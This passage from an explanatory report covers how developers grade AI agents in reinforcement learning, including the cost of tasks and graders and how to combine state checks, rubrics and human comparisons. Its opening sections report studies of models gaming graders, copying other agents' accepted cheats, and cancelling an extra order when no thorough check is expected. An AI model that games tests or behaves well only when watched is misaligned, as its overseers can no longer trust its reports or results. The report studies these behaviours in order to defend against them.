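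Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting* all worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With it, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is following instructions when it cheats, so rewarding the cheating no longer teaches it to break rules.

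Anthropic also describes separate work in which researchers trained a model to imitate examples of cheating, using prompts that asked it to cheat. That model did not learn to cheat when nobody asked. Under reinforcement learning, by contrast, inoculation limited what the model learned besides cheating, but it didn't fix the grader or teach the model to do the task.

One risk is that the model learns to predict what its grader rewards and acts on that prediction, which OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*. OpenAI compares this to a medical image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of recognising the disease. Both look correct as long as the shortcut gives the same result as the real goal. A reward-seeking agent might do the refund task correctly when it expects a thorough state check, but cancel the second order when it doesn't.

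Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the others.

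In training, giving a cheat a zero may not be enough if other agents can read about it. Developers who let agents share notes or reuse earlier attempts would also need to remove the cheats from the record.

After a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly a model could behave. It has been repairing or removing the training environments that encourage misconduct.

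### How the defences compare

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. None of the defences has worked against every kind of error, so a developer has to choose one based on what the agent could exploit.

**Hidden and protected checks** are the most direct way to prevent tampering. If the agent cannot edit the tests or read the expected result, it cannot overwrite the tests or copy the answer. In an audit of graders for tool-using agents, closing such gaps cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. Secrecy alone offers less protection in training than on a benchmark, because the agent can learn something from every score about what the hidden check accepts. Secrecy also doesn't supply missing tests, and asking a model to write them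 is risky. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model had written as repairs rejected the correct solution.

Stronger judges make fewer errors in applying a rubric, as the comparison of GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B showed. Researchers can also retrain a judge on the tricks that have fooled it. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse, but a fresh search still found phrases that fooled the new judge between 9% and 31% of the time. Using a perfect grader occasionally is not enough either. In the arithmetic experiments with planted faults, preventing a collapse required using the correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

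**Evidence requirements** limit what a judge can assume. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Huawei to answer questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, one model extracts the value from the response, and code compares it with the correct value. The extracting model can't see the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reporting what the response contains. A judge grades the remaining criteria without seeing the image, so it can't credit the response for something that only the image shows. This is meant to prevent the same kind of mistake as the "unstated content" errors in the medical rubrics. The method reduced false positives and raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on answer checks alone. SAURON applies similar evidence requirements to agents' trajectories,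 but its developers did not train an agent against it.

**Refreshed criteria** address what a rubric leaves out. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric for each question, score a pool of answers, compare the two best and add criteria that separated them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different versions of the rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of a stronger version of the same model:

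| Rubric used in training | General questions | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| The same, with answers from more varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

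Excellent answers helped more than good ones, as the theory predicts. The improvement is real but somewhat overstated, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results. The rubrics were refined before training, so their criteria could still go out of date as the model changed. For reward models, the equivalent of refining rubrics is to keep collecting new human choices during training, which is slow and expensive.

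**Early stopping** means ending training before the grader fails, on the assumption that it eventually will. The reward keeps rising even after that point, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model itself. They had the model write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods converge as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have stopped there without needing the panel's scores.

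However, the signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the last steps of training. In medicine, the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model produced by these last steps.

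## What does each method cost, and which tasks suit it?

Stronger judges, protected checks and fresh human choices make a grader harder to exploit, but they cost money. A developer pays once per task to build a grader, then pays to run it on every attempt. A state check takes a lot of work to build but costs almost nothing to run, while a rubric costs money both to write and to apply. Human comparison needs little preparation but is very expensive to repeat for every attempt.

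### What a task costs to build

Developers usually buy a task and its grader together, so the reported prices cover both. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. Prices of $20,000 came up for especially complex software engineering, but they were rare. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gives a wider range for Mercor, from $50 to $10,000, and uses $2,000 as his example for a law task. Much of the price covers experts' time. If a task takes ten hours and the expert earns $150 an hour, Mercor spends $1,500 before adding its margin.

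Foody also says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost one developer $100 million a month. Mercor's entire revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, so the typical price is probably well below $2,000.

Long rubrics cost more. The bankers who created BankerToolBench spent an average of at least 57 hours on each task, which would cost about $8,600 at $150 an hour.

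The environment is a separate expense. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. If 300 tasks share the environment, that adds about $67 per task for the website or $1,000 for the complex product. Exclusive rights to environments and tasks cost four to five times as much as shared rights. A high price does not guarantee quality, and one researcher at an AI laboratory complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

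### Tasks that a model writes

Language models can write some tasks and state checks for a few dollars or less. *UI-Mate* (2026) explains why people find this work slow: the instruction, the starting state and the check all have to agree with one another. Its software requires every generated check, R, to satisfy

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

where E₀ is the starting state and E* is a state in which the task is complete. A check that breaks this rule is faulty, but a check that satisfies it may still be too loose. In the refund task, the narrow check gives 0 before the lamp's refund and 1 after it, yet it also passes attempt B, which cancelled the second order. UI-Mate therefore adds a second stage that tests whether the check matches the instruction, and repairs it if not.

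*AutoGym* (2026) reports that each generated task cost $2 to $8, and estimates that an expert's version would cost $500 to $1,000. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports about $1 for each accepted task in which an agent operates a computer. The lowest costs are 27 cents per environment in *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which generated 1,118 of them, and 8 cents in *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generated 1,040.

These figures leave out some of the work needed to make a task reliable. AutoGym's figure excludes the cost of having people validate a sample of the tasks. GUI-GENESIS kept about 17% of its environments even though they had failed the software's own verification.

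Generation works best when the answer follows from the environment. AutoGym defines the environment's data first and computes the answer from it, so the answer is correct for that data. This wouldn't work for a slide deck, which has no answer to compute. Foody says that a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, but his company, Mercor, sells the human alternative and so has a financial interest in that claim.

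### How much compute a task uses

A cheap task can still be expensive to train on. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

This is the cost of using one task in one training run. Developers also reuse tasks in research and later runs, and five uses would bring the total to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that saving money on a task that will use this much compute makes little sense, because a poor task wastes that compute. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

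The $15 is what customers paid for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a developer could have sold the same computing power to customers. Prices for leading models are now higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists $25 for Claude Opus 5.

Charging the output price for every token is a simplification. Much of an agent's trajectory consists of results from tools, which the model reads at a lower input price. But the model also rereads the earlier part of the trajectory after each tool call, at a discounted price for stored text. Suppose the agent writes 100,000 of the 500,000 tokens, reads the other 400,000 from tools, and makes 100 tool calls. If it rereads an average of 250,000 tokens each time, one attempt costs the following:

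| Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 written | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| 400,000 read for the first time | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 25 million reread | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| **One attempt** | **$12.20** | **$17.00** |
| **64 attempts** | **$781** | **$1,088** |
| 64 attempts, with the output price for all 500,000 tokens | $1,280 | $800 |

At late-2026 prices, Mechanize's $480 estimate therefore becomes roughly $800 to $1,300, or $4,000 to $6,400 over five uses. The other assumptions are less certain. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues were seeing trajectories of about 100,000 tokens, and they reached 500,000 by assuming another year of fivefold growth. They also assumed groups of 64 attempts, while Kolavi and colleagues call 4 to 16 typical, and a group of 16 would cost a quarter as much. The estimate uses the prices developers charge, which are higher than their own costs,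 but it leaves out the compute for updating the model.

Foody describes a real training run that used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of compute, or about $278 per task. It raised the score of GLM 4.7, an open model, from 4.7% to 26.6% on Mercor's corporate law tasks. He doesn't say how many attempts the model made at each task, but the cost is the same order of magnitude as Mechanize's estimate. The prediction about prices looks right for some demanding professional tasks and too high for ordinary ones.

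### What it costs to grade 64 attempts

Running a state check on 64 attempts costs almost nothing, because the check is an ordinary program that only has to read some records. The developer also pays to run the environment, but that expense is the same with any grader.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* reports that grading 100 personal-assistant attempts against a rubric cost $298 using SAURON with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is $2.98 per attempt, or about $191 for 64 attempts.

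The cost of human comparison depends on the hourly rate and how long each pair takes to compare. *Counsel* (2026) reports that people needed about 20 minutes to review a τ-bench trajectory and 30 minutes to review one from a coding benchmark, so a pair would take about 40 to 60 minutes. Experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) took 68 minutes to compare two sets of plans and code, and GDPval's experts took over an hour. The table assumes one hour per pair and Foody's rate of $150 an hour.

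| Grader | Basis | Cost for 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| State check | a program reads the final state | almost nothing |
| SAURON with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.08 per attempt | $5 |
| AutoRubric | $0.76 per attempt | $49 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | $2.35 per attempt | $150 |
| SAURON | $2.98 per attempt | $191 |
| Gandalf | $3.88 per attempt | $248 |
| Archipelago | $20.58 per attempt | $1,317 |
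| People compare each attempt with one anchor | 63 comparisons | $9,450 |
| People run a seeded knockout | 126 comparisons | $18,900 |
| People compare every pair | 2,016 comparisons | $302,400 |

Comparing every pair costs by far the most. But even the cheapest human method in the table costs several times as much as most tasks do, and the developer would have to pay that cost again in the next run.

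Pay also varies widely. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour in early December 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the platforms' medians ranged from $24 to $300. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertisements offering attorneys up to $400. At that rate, the cost of the 63 anchor comparisons would rise to $25,200. The people hired may earn less than the advertised rates.

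Developers can spread the cost of human comparisons over many attempts by training a reward model on them. If they buy 5,000 one-hour comparisons for $750,000 and use the reward model to grade a million attempts, the human work costs 75 cents per attempt. That is less than SAURON costs with GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers have to buy more comparisons as the agent changes.

Using a smaller model as the judge saves far more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SAURON cost 97% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its F1 fell only from 0.96 to 0.91. But it accepted 63 unmet criteria instead of 21, and an agent may learn to exploit such errors. Over five runs, the larger model would add about $930 to the cost of a task. The extra cost is probably worth paying if the task cost $2,000 and each run uses hundreds of dollars of compute.

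Slow grading can also delay training, because the algorithm needs the scores before it can update the model. When grading eight attempts at a time, SAURON took 3.6 minutes to grade ten attempts and Gandalf took 7.8. At that pace, 64 attempts would take SAURON about 23 minutes and Gandalf about 50, though a developer could grade more attempts in parallel.

### Records and code

Cost narrows the choice of grader, but the task matters more. A developer needs to know whether the final state shows that the agent succeeded, whether experts would agree on the criteria, and whether people can recognise quality they can't put into words. Anthropic suggests testing the criteria by checking whether two experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on an attempt.

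Filing an expense report or updating a customer's address leaves a record that a program can read, and experts would rarely disagree about whether that record is correct. A state check that also covers unrequested changes is therefore the best choice for tasks that change records in business software. The environment's high price is also easier to justify because hundreds of tasks can use the same copy of an application.

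Code is almost as easy to grade, but tests can miss poor design. Experienced developers recognise good design more easily than they can define it in advance. Anthropic says evaluations of coding agents typically use tests for correctness and a rubric for overall quality. The rubric is most useful when other people will maintain the code. For a script that someone will run once and delete, good tests may be enough.

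### Research reports, spreadsheets and slide decks

Checking that a research report was saved confirms that the agent wrote something, but not that the report is true or complete. Anthropic suggests exact matching for facts with definite answers, such as a company's quarterly revenue. It also suggests separate checks that the sources support the claims, that the report covers the key facts, and that the sources are authoritative. A rubric can include all of these. Experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, so comparing reports is a better way to judge how well each one brings the material together. In training, a model usually has to make these comparisons because people would take too long.

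Research tasks can be relatively cheap to build. Foody says the early environments for research agents gave the agent a search tool and had experts write rubrics, and didn't require filling copies of office applications with data.

Experts can often agree on the correct figures in a spreadsheet and on whether a cell should contain a formula. The best choice is usually a rubric with a judge that can open the file and recalculate the results. If the inputs and layout are fixed, code can check much of the work at a lower cost.

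Slide decks are harder to write rubrics for because there may be many good ways to present the same material. Foody says the author of a rubric has to think of ten different decks that could work and dozens of possible mistakes. An experienced manager may see at once which of two decks is better without working through all those possibilities.

The AA-Briefcase benchmark grades office work with both a rubric and comparisons, and the two methods can give very different results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% on the rubric and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.8%, but their Elo ratings from comparisons were 1800 and 1611. That gap implies Opus 5.5's work would win about 75% of comparisons between the two. A reward based only on this rubric would be almost the same for both models' work, despite a large difference in analysis and presentation.

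*GDPval*'s experts compared such files by hand, but a model can do it if it is shown what a person would see. The judge in *WorkFactory* (2026) receives the original request, the reference files, and each submission's text and page images. The images show problems that extracted text would miss, such as overlapping labels or the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs. The judge must inspect each submission separately before comparing them, and treat a missing or corrupt file as a serious failure. It then picks a winner or declares a tie, and lists up to ten differences that decided the result. *WorkFactory* used this judge to rate finished agents, so the results don't show how well it would work as a training reward.

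### Conversations with customers

A conversation with a customer often has a recorded outcome that code can check, but its quality also depends on the messages. In an example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A state check confirms that the agent processed the refund and resolved the support ticket. Other code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A rubric covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answers on the company's policy.

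Experts would probably agree on most of these criteria, although they might disagree about empathy. People can recognise a warm reply more easily than they can define one, but asking them to choose the better conversation is risky if they can't see the records. Reading 64 conversations at 20 minutes each would also take about 21 hours and cost about $3,200. People's time is better spent checking a sample of the judge's verdicts, so that the developer can use the disagreements to improve the rubric.

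### Tasks on the live web

When an agent works on someone else's live website, the developer usually can't access the site's database or reset it between attempts. One solution is to copy the site. The environments in *WebAnything* (2026) run locally with fixed starting data, so a program can restore them before each attempt and check the final answer or state. But a copy may lack the features that make the real web difficult for agents.

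Browser Use, which makes software for web-browsing agents, trains on the live web instead. Yue explains in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* how the company turns its users' requests into tasks. It removes requests that would submit a form, make a purchase or take another irreversible action, because hundreds of attempts would repeat that action on a real site. It also removes requests that are vague, impossible or too easy, and replaces personal details with invented ones. About 5% of the sampled requests remain. The company creates a rubric for each of these and grades attempts as follows.

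1. Nine models attempt the task twice each, which produces 18 trajectories.
2. An agent built on Claude Fable 5 searches the trajectories for the correct answer, the ways of reaching it and the common mistakes.
3. The agent opens the live site, checks each fact that it plans to use and records the date. It marks claims such as "this value appears nowhere on the site" separately, because no search can prove them.
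4. It writes criteria that each test one thing, with weights that add up to 100.
5. A grader marks each criterion and cites the step in the trajectory that contains the evidence. Code adds up the weights of the criteria met, and sets the score to zero if the grader reports lying, fabrication or reward hacking.

The company's first method had a judge read one trajectory at a time and update the rubric after each. If an agent wrongly said that a page had seven listings, the judge had no other evidence and could record the number as a fact. Later attempts with the correct number would then fail. On hard tasks, the judge was still changing the rubric 59% of the time in the ninth round. An agent that reads all 18 trajectories together can see where they disagree and check the site to find out which is right.

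Browser Use then grades the same trajectories repeatedly. If a verdict changes, the agent that wrote the rubric receives the conflicting explanations and rewrites the criterion more precisely. The company drops tasks whose verdicts still change after three rounds. It also drops tasks that agents interpret differently or whose answers will soon be out of date. In the remaining tasks, fewer than 1% of verdicts change when the grader regrades a trajectory.

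This shows that the grader is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct. Yue doesn't compare them with those of human experts or report the results of training an agent on them. A fact that was correct when the agent checked it can also change later, so somebody has to keep checking the rubrics. The method suits finding information on sites that change slowly. An agent learning to place orders or edit accounts is safer to train and easier to grade on a copied site with a state check.

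### Design and other matters of taste

For a poster or a logo, a program can check that the file opens and has the right dimensions. A rubric can also require legible text and the client's colours, but two posters can meet every criterion while one is plainly better. Designers may not agree on why, and some of their disagreement reflects different tastes rather than mistakes. Human choices are the best signal here, but the developer has to decide whose taste the agent should learn, since the client's customers might choose differently from designers.

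Human comparison is also cheaper for this kind of work. If people take two minutes to compare two posters and earn $90 an hour, each comparison costs $3. Using one of 64 posters as the anchor and comparing the other 63 with it would cost $189, about the same as grading 64 personal-assistant attempts with SAURON. Collecting thousands of these quick comparisons to train a reward model would also be affordable. Short stories and long videos take longer to compare, so the saving would be smaller.

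| Task | Does the final state show success? | Would experts agree on criteria? | Can people recognise quality they can't specify? | Main grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record changes in business software | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed | State check |
| Code | Mostly | On correctness more than design | Sometimes | Tests, with a rubric if others will maintain the code |
| Web research reports | No | On facts more than completeness | Yes | Rubric for facts and sources, comparisons for the whole |
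| Spreadsheets | Partly | Mostly | Sometimes | Rubric with a judge that opens the file |
| Slide decks | Very little | Partly | Yes | Rubric for content, comparisons for presentation |
| Conversations with customers | Partly | Mostly | Sometimes | State check for actions, rubric for messages |
| Finding information on the live web | No state to inspect | Yes, if the task is clear | Rarely needed | Rubric with dated facts, applied to the trajectory |
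| Design and other matters of taste | Only the file's format | Often not | Yes | Human choices, usually through a reward model |

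## How are the three methods combined in one grader?

Most tasks in the previous section's table need more than one kind of grading, but GRPO requires a single reward for each attempt. The developer therefore has to choose a rule for combining the scores.

The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 if every part passes and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum multiplies each part's score by its weight and adds the results, so a strong part can make up for a weak one. A third rule gives an attempt its quality score if it passes a gate, and zero otherwise.

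### The refund task under each rule

On the refund rubric, attempt A scored 0.64 and attempt B scored 0.71, even though B cancelled the customer's second order. Making "no other order changed" a gate would reduce B's score to 0 and leave A's at 0.64.

The table applies several rules to a group of eight attempts: one like A, three like B and four that do nothing. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage in brackets. The state check requires the refund and an email, with no other changes.

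| Rule | Attempt A | Each attempt like B | Each idle attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 0.64 (+0.73) | 0.71 (+1.08) | 0.29 (−0.99) |
| Every criterion must pass | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Half state check, half rubric | 0.82 (+2.36) | 0.36 (+0.23) | 0.14 (−0.76) |
| Gate on other orders, then rubric | 0.64 (+2.03) | 0 (−1.08) | 0.29 (+0.30) |
| Gate on the whole state check, then rubric | 0.64 (+2.65) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (−0.38) |

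If an attempt must pass everything to earn a reward, the agent learns nothing here, because A fails for its false email and B for cancelling an order. With a weighted sum, A scores highest, but B scores higher than the idle attempts, so training slightly reinforces the cancellation.

Which attempt scores higher under a weighted sum also depends on the weights. If the state check has less than 1/15 of the total weight, B outscores A. If it has more than half, an attempt that passes the check always outscores one that fails. The SWE-RM reward for code adds 1 to the score of any patch that passes the tests, which is nearly the same as giving the check half the weight.

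Idle attempts pass the gate on other orders and keep their points for leaving the second order alone, so training reinforces doing nothing. Extending the gate to the whole state check fixes this, but then only A passes. Training therefore strongly reinforces everything A did, including the false explanation. The rubric can count against A's email only when another attempt passes the gate with a better email.

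### Why a larger weight may not set priorities

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates that when all criteria have equal weight, an answer that names the wrong capital of France can outscore the correct answer, "Paris", by including a heading and a friendly closing.

Changing the weights doesn't always help if one goal is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

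The researchers then added a gate, so that only correct answers earned the length reward. They tested this with GRPO and with GDPO, their variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately. The average covers five sets of problems, including AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Length reward goes to | Training method | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
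| Before training | none | 55.4% | 68.0% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 68.3% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 68.3% | 29.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 70.3% | 12.3% |

The gate shifted the model's effort away from brevity with both methods, but it raised average accuracy only with GDPO.

Without a gate, GDPO can let a small difference in rubric scores cancel out the state check. Suppose a group contains only A and B, and the state check and the rubric have equal weight. The state check gives A an advantage of +1 and B −1. B scores only 0.07 higher on the rubric, but separate standardisation turns this gap into −1 for A and +1 for B. Both totals are zero, so the agent learns nothing from the cancelled order. If B has to pass the state check to earn its rubric score, A has the higher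 advantage on both parts.

### When a gate is too harsh to learn from

If all eight attempts cancel the second order, the gate gives them all zero and training has no signal. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody says a model learns well from a task when it fails on a single attempt but succeeds once or twice in 16. If all 16 attempts are completely wrong, he considers it more or less hopeless.

Sampling more responses may not be enough to get one that meets a rubric criterion. *RuACT* (2026) examined criteria that none of a model's first eight responses met. At least one response met the criterion in 17% of cases with 32 responses and in only 21% with 64. But putting the missing criterion in the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from about 1% to 91%, which shows that the model could do what the criterion required but rarely did so unprompted.

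A developer could therefore state the gate's condition in the prompt for some training attempts, though the agent must eventually learn to meet it without the reminder. The developer could also start with a weighted sum, which can still give different scores to attempts that fail the state check, and add the gate once some attempts pass.

A gate also makes a judge's mistakes more serious. In the banking tests described earlier, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected about 7% of the criteria that an attempt had met. If five such criteria were gates and the errors were independent, about 30% of attempts that met all five would get zero. With the stricter GPT-6.1-Sol as the judge, about 59% would. Gates are therefore safest when code can check them.

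### How published tools express the mixture

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents has an example in which a coding agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. The settings list five graders:

- tests that empty and missing passwords are rejected
- a rubric for code quality
- three programs that look for style errors, type errors and security problems
- a state check that the security log recorded a blocked login
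- a check that the agent read the relevant files, edited a file and ran the tests

Anthropic includes all five for illustration and says tests and a rubric are usually enough. The last grader conflicts with the guide's advice to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. The support agent's graders, described in the previous section, also combine a state check with a rubric and limits on the agent's actions.

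Neither example specifies how to combine the results. Anthropic lists three options: the combined score must reach a threshold, every grader must pass, or the developer uses a hybrid of the two. It recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

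OpenAI's *Graders* documentation, now filed under its older products, describes how developers can write a formula to combine scores. In one example, a model has to extract a name and an email address, and the formula is (name + email) / 2. The name can earn partial credit, but the email must match exactly. An answer with the wrong email can still earn up to 0.5. If the two scores were multiplied instead, a wrong email would reduce the reward to zero. Taking the lower score would make the reward depend on the weaker part. OpenAI advises developers to use scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

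OpenEnv's *Rubrics* describes ready-made components for the same rules. "WeightedSum" adds scores, "Gate" returns zero below a threshold, and "LLMJudge" gets a score from a language model. "Sequential" runs graders in order and stops at the first zero, which can save money if the state check comes before the judge. If half of 64 attempts fail the check, a developer using SAURON at $2.98 per attempt would save about $95.

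In OpenEnv's main coding example, the code must compile, and the reward is then 70% tests and 30% style. Tidy code that compiles but passes no tests therefore earns 0.3. A stricter version in the same tutorial also requires at least half of the tests to pass, so the same code would get zero.

Some libraries, including OpenEnv, call any reward function a "rubric", even one that only checks whether a message is 5 to 20 characters long.

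NVIDIA's *Verification Patterns*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym library, lists four kinds of grader: comparison with a known answer, a check of executed code or the resulting state, a language model judge, and a reward model trained on human preferences. NVIDIA presents them as choices for different tasks and gives no rule for combining them.

### Testing a rubric against human rankings

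People's preferences can improve a grader without contributing directly to the reward. Foody says a rubric should rank 100 attempts in the same order as people would. To test this, Mercor has the model it wants to improve make ten attempts and scores them all. It then uses automated checks and human reviewers to look for scores that don't match the task's goals. Mercor sometimes also tests its automated graders against people's pairwise preferences. OpenAI likewise recommends confirming that a grader ranks answers in the same order as experts do.

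Ten attempts form 45 pairs, so ranking even a few attempts can reveal many disagreements. In the refund task, eight of the ten people who saw the database changes preferred A, while the rubric preferred B. This disagreement would show the developer the problem before training, but not whether to fix it with a larger penalty or a gate.

Foody gives no figures for how closely Mercor's rubrics match human rankings. A developer would need to repeat that comparison as the agent changes.

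### ARGO: searching for a rubric that matches preferences

OpenAI researchers have automated the opposite process, which starts with preferences and searches for a rubric that explains them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call their method ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). It repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate rubrics.
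2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the software measures how closely its preferences match those of a reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched well.
4. The software rewrites the writer's prompt based on what worked.

A rubric fits better when it brings the judge's probability closer to the reward model's, even if both already favor the same response. If the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of being preferred, a rubric that leads the judge to 75% fits better than one that leads it to 55%.

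Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For the first group, rubrics fitted to the reward model were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to people's choices. The researchers think the reward model smooths out inconsistent choices. However, in their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same in this comparison, the comparison favours the rubrics fitted to that model.

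The rubrics reveal some undesirable preferences. The ordinary users' rubric rewarded concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and confident answers that accepted the user's premise. The experts' rubric gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. The two groups also saw different requests and responses, which may explain part of the difference. In another test, a reward model for web pages scored a page with broken buttons higher because of its layout.

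A rubric fitted to mistaken preferences contains the same mistakes. In the earlier example, ten people read only the refund emails, and seven of them chose B. ARGO would search for criteria that explain their choices, such as warmth and detail. A criterion against cancelling other orders would lower the match with their preferences, so the search would tend to discard it. The developer would also lose an independent check, because agreement between the rubric and the preferences would no longer be evidence that either was right.

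In return, the developer can read and change the criteria, which is much harder to do with a reward model's internal numbers. Sodhi and colleagues have not shown that editing a rubric removes the unwanted behaviour from a model trained with the edited rubric.

ARGO's early rubrics for the expert group had many gates and score limits, while the later, more accurate ones mostly dropped them. Sodhi and colleagues found the gates easy to misapply. A judge had to interpret these gates, and accuracy was measured by how well the rubrics imitated a reward model, so the result is not evidence against a gate that reads a database to protect a customer's order.

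### Adding criteria from pairs during training

ARGO produces one rubric for a whole field. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead add criteria to each question's rubric while a model trains. Their example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that doesn't, even though the difference is obvious when the two are side by side.

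At each training step, the current model writes eight responses to a question, and an earlier version of the model writes eight more. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the software adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric, and a judge grades the responses with the longer rubric. People do not take part in these comparisons.

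Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general requests and, separately, on expert science and mathematics questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another model's, and its adjusted version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The GPQA-Diamond results come from the training on expert questions.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
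|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| The same, with generic criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| The same, with criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (initial model) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (previous step's model) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

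Criteria from pairs raised the AlpacaEval result by up to 8.6 percentage points over the human-written rubric alone, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points after adjustment for answer length. The human-written rubric did not improve the adjusted result. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the gain in both cases, even though some of the new criteria penalised excessive detail.

Comparing pairs worked better than studying single responses on all three measures, though the experiments covered only written answers. In the refund task, the model comparing attempts could add a criterion penalizing B's cancellation only if its input included the trajectory or the final state.

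A later method, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), adds a criterion only when the existing rubric fails to separate two responses. This avoids unnecessary criteria. It would not fix the refund rubric, though, because that rubric already separates A and B but ranks them in the wrong order.

### What rubrics, code and an overall score each contribute

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, measured the value of each part of a combined grader. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each request, and another model writes code to check exact requirements such as a word limit or a required phrase. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, and separately gives the whole response an overall score. The reward is

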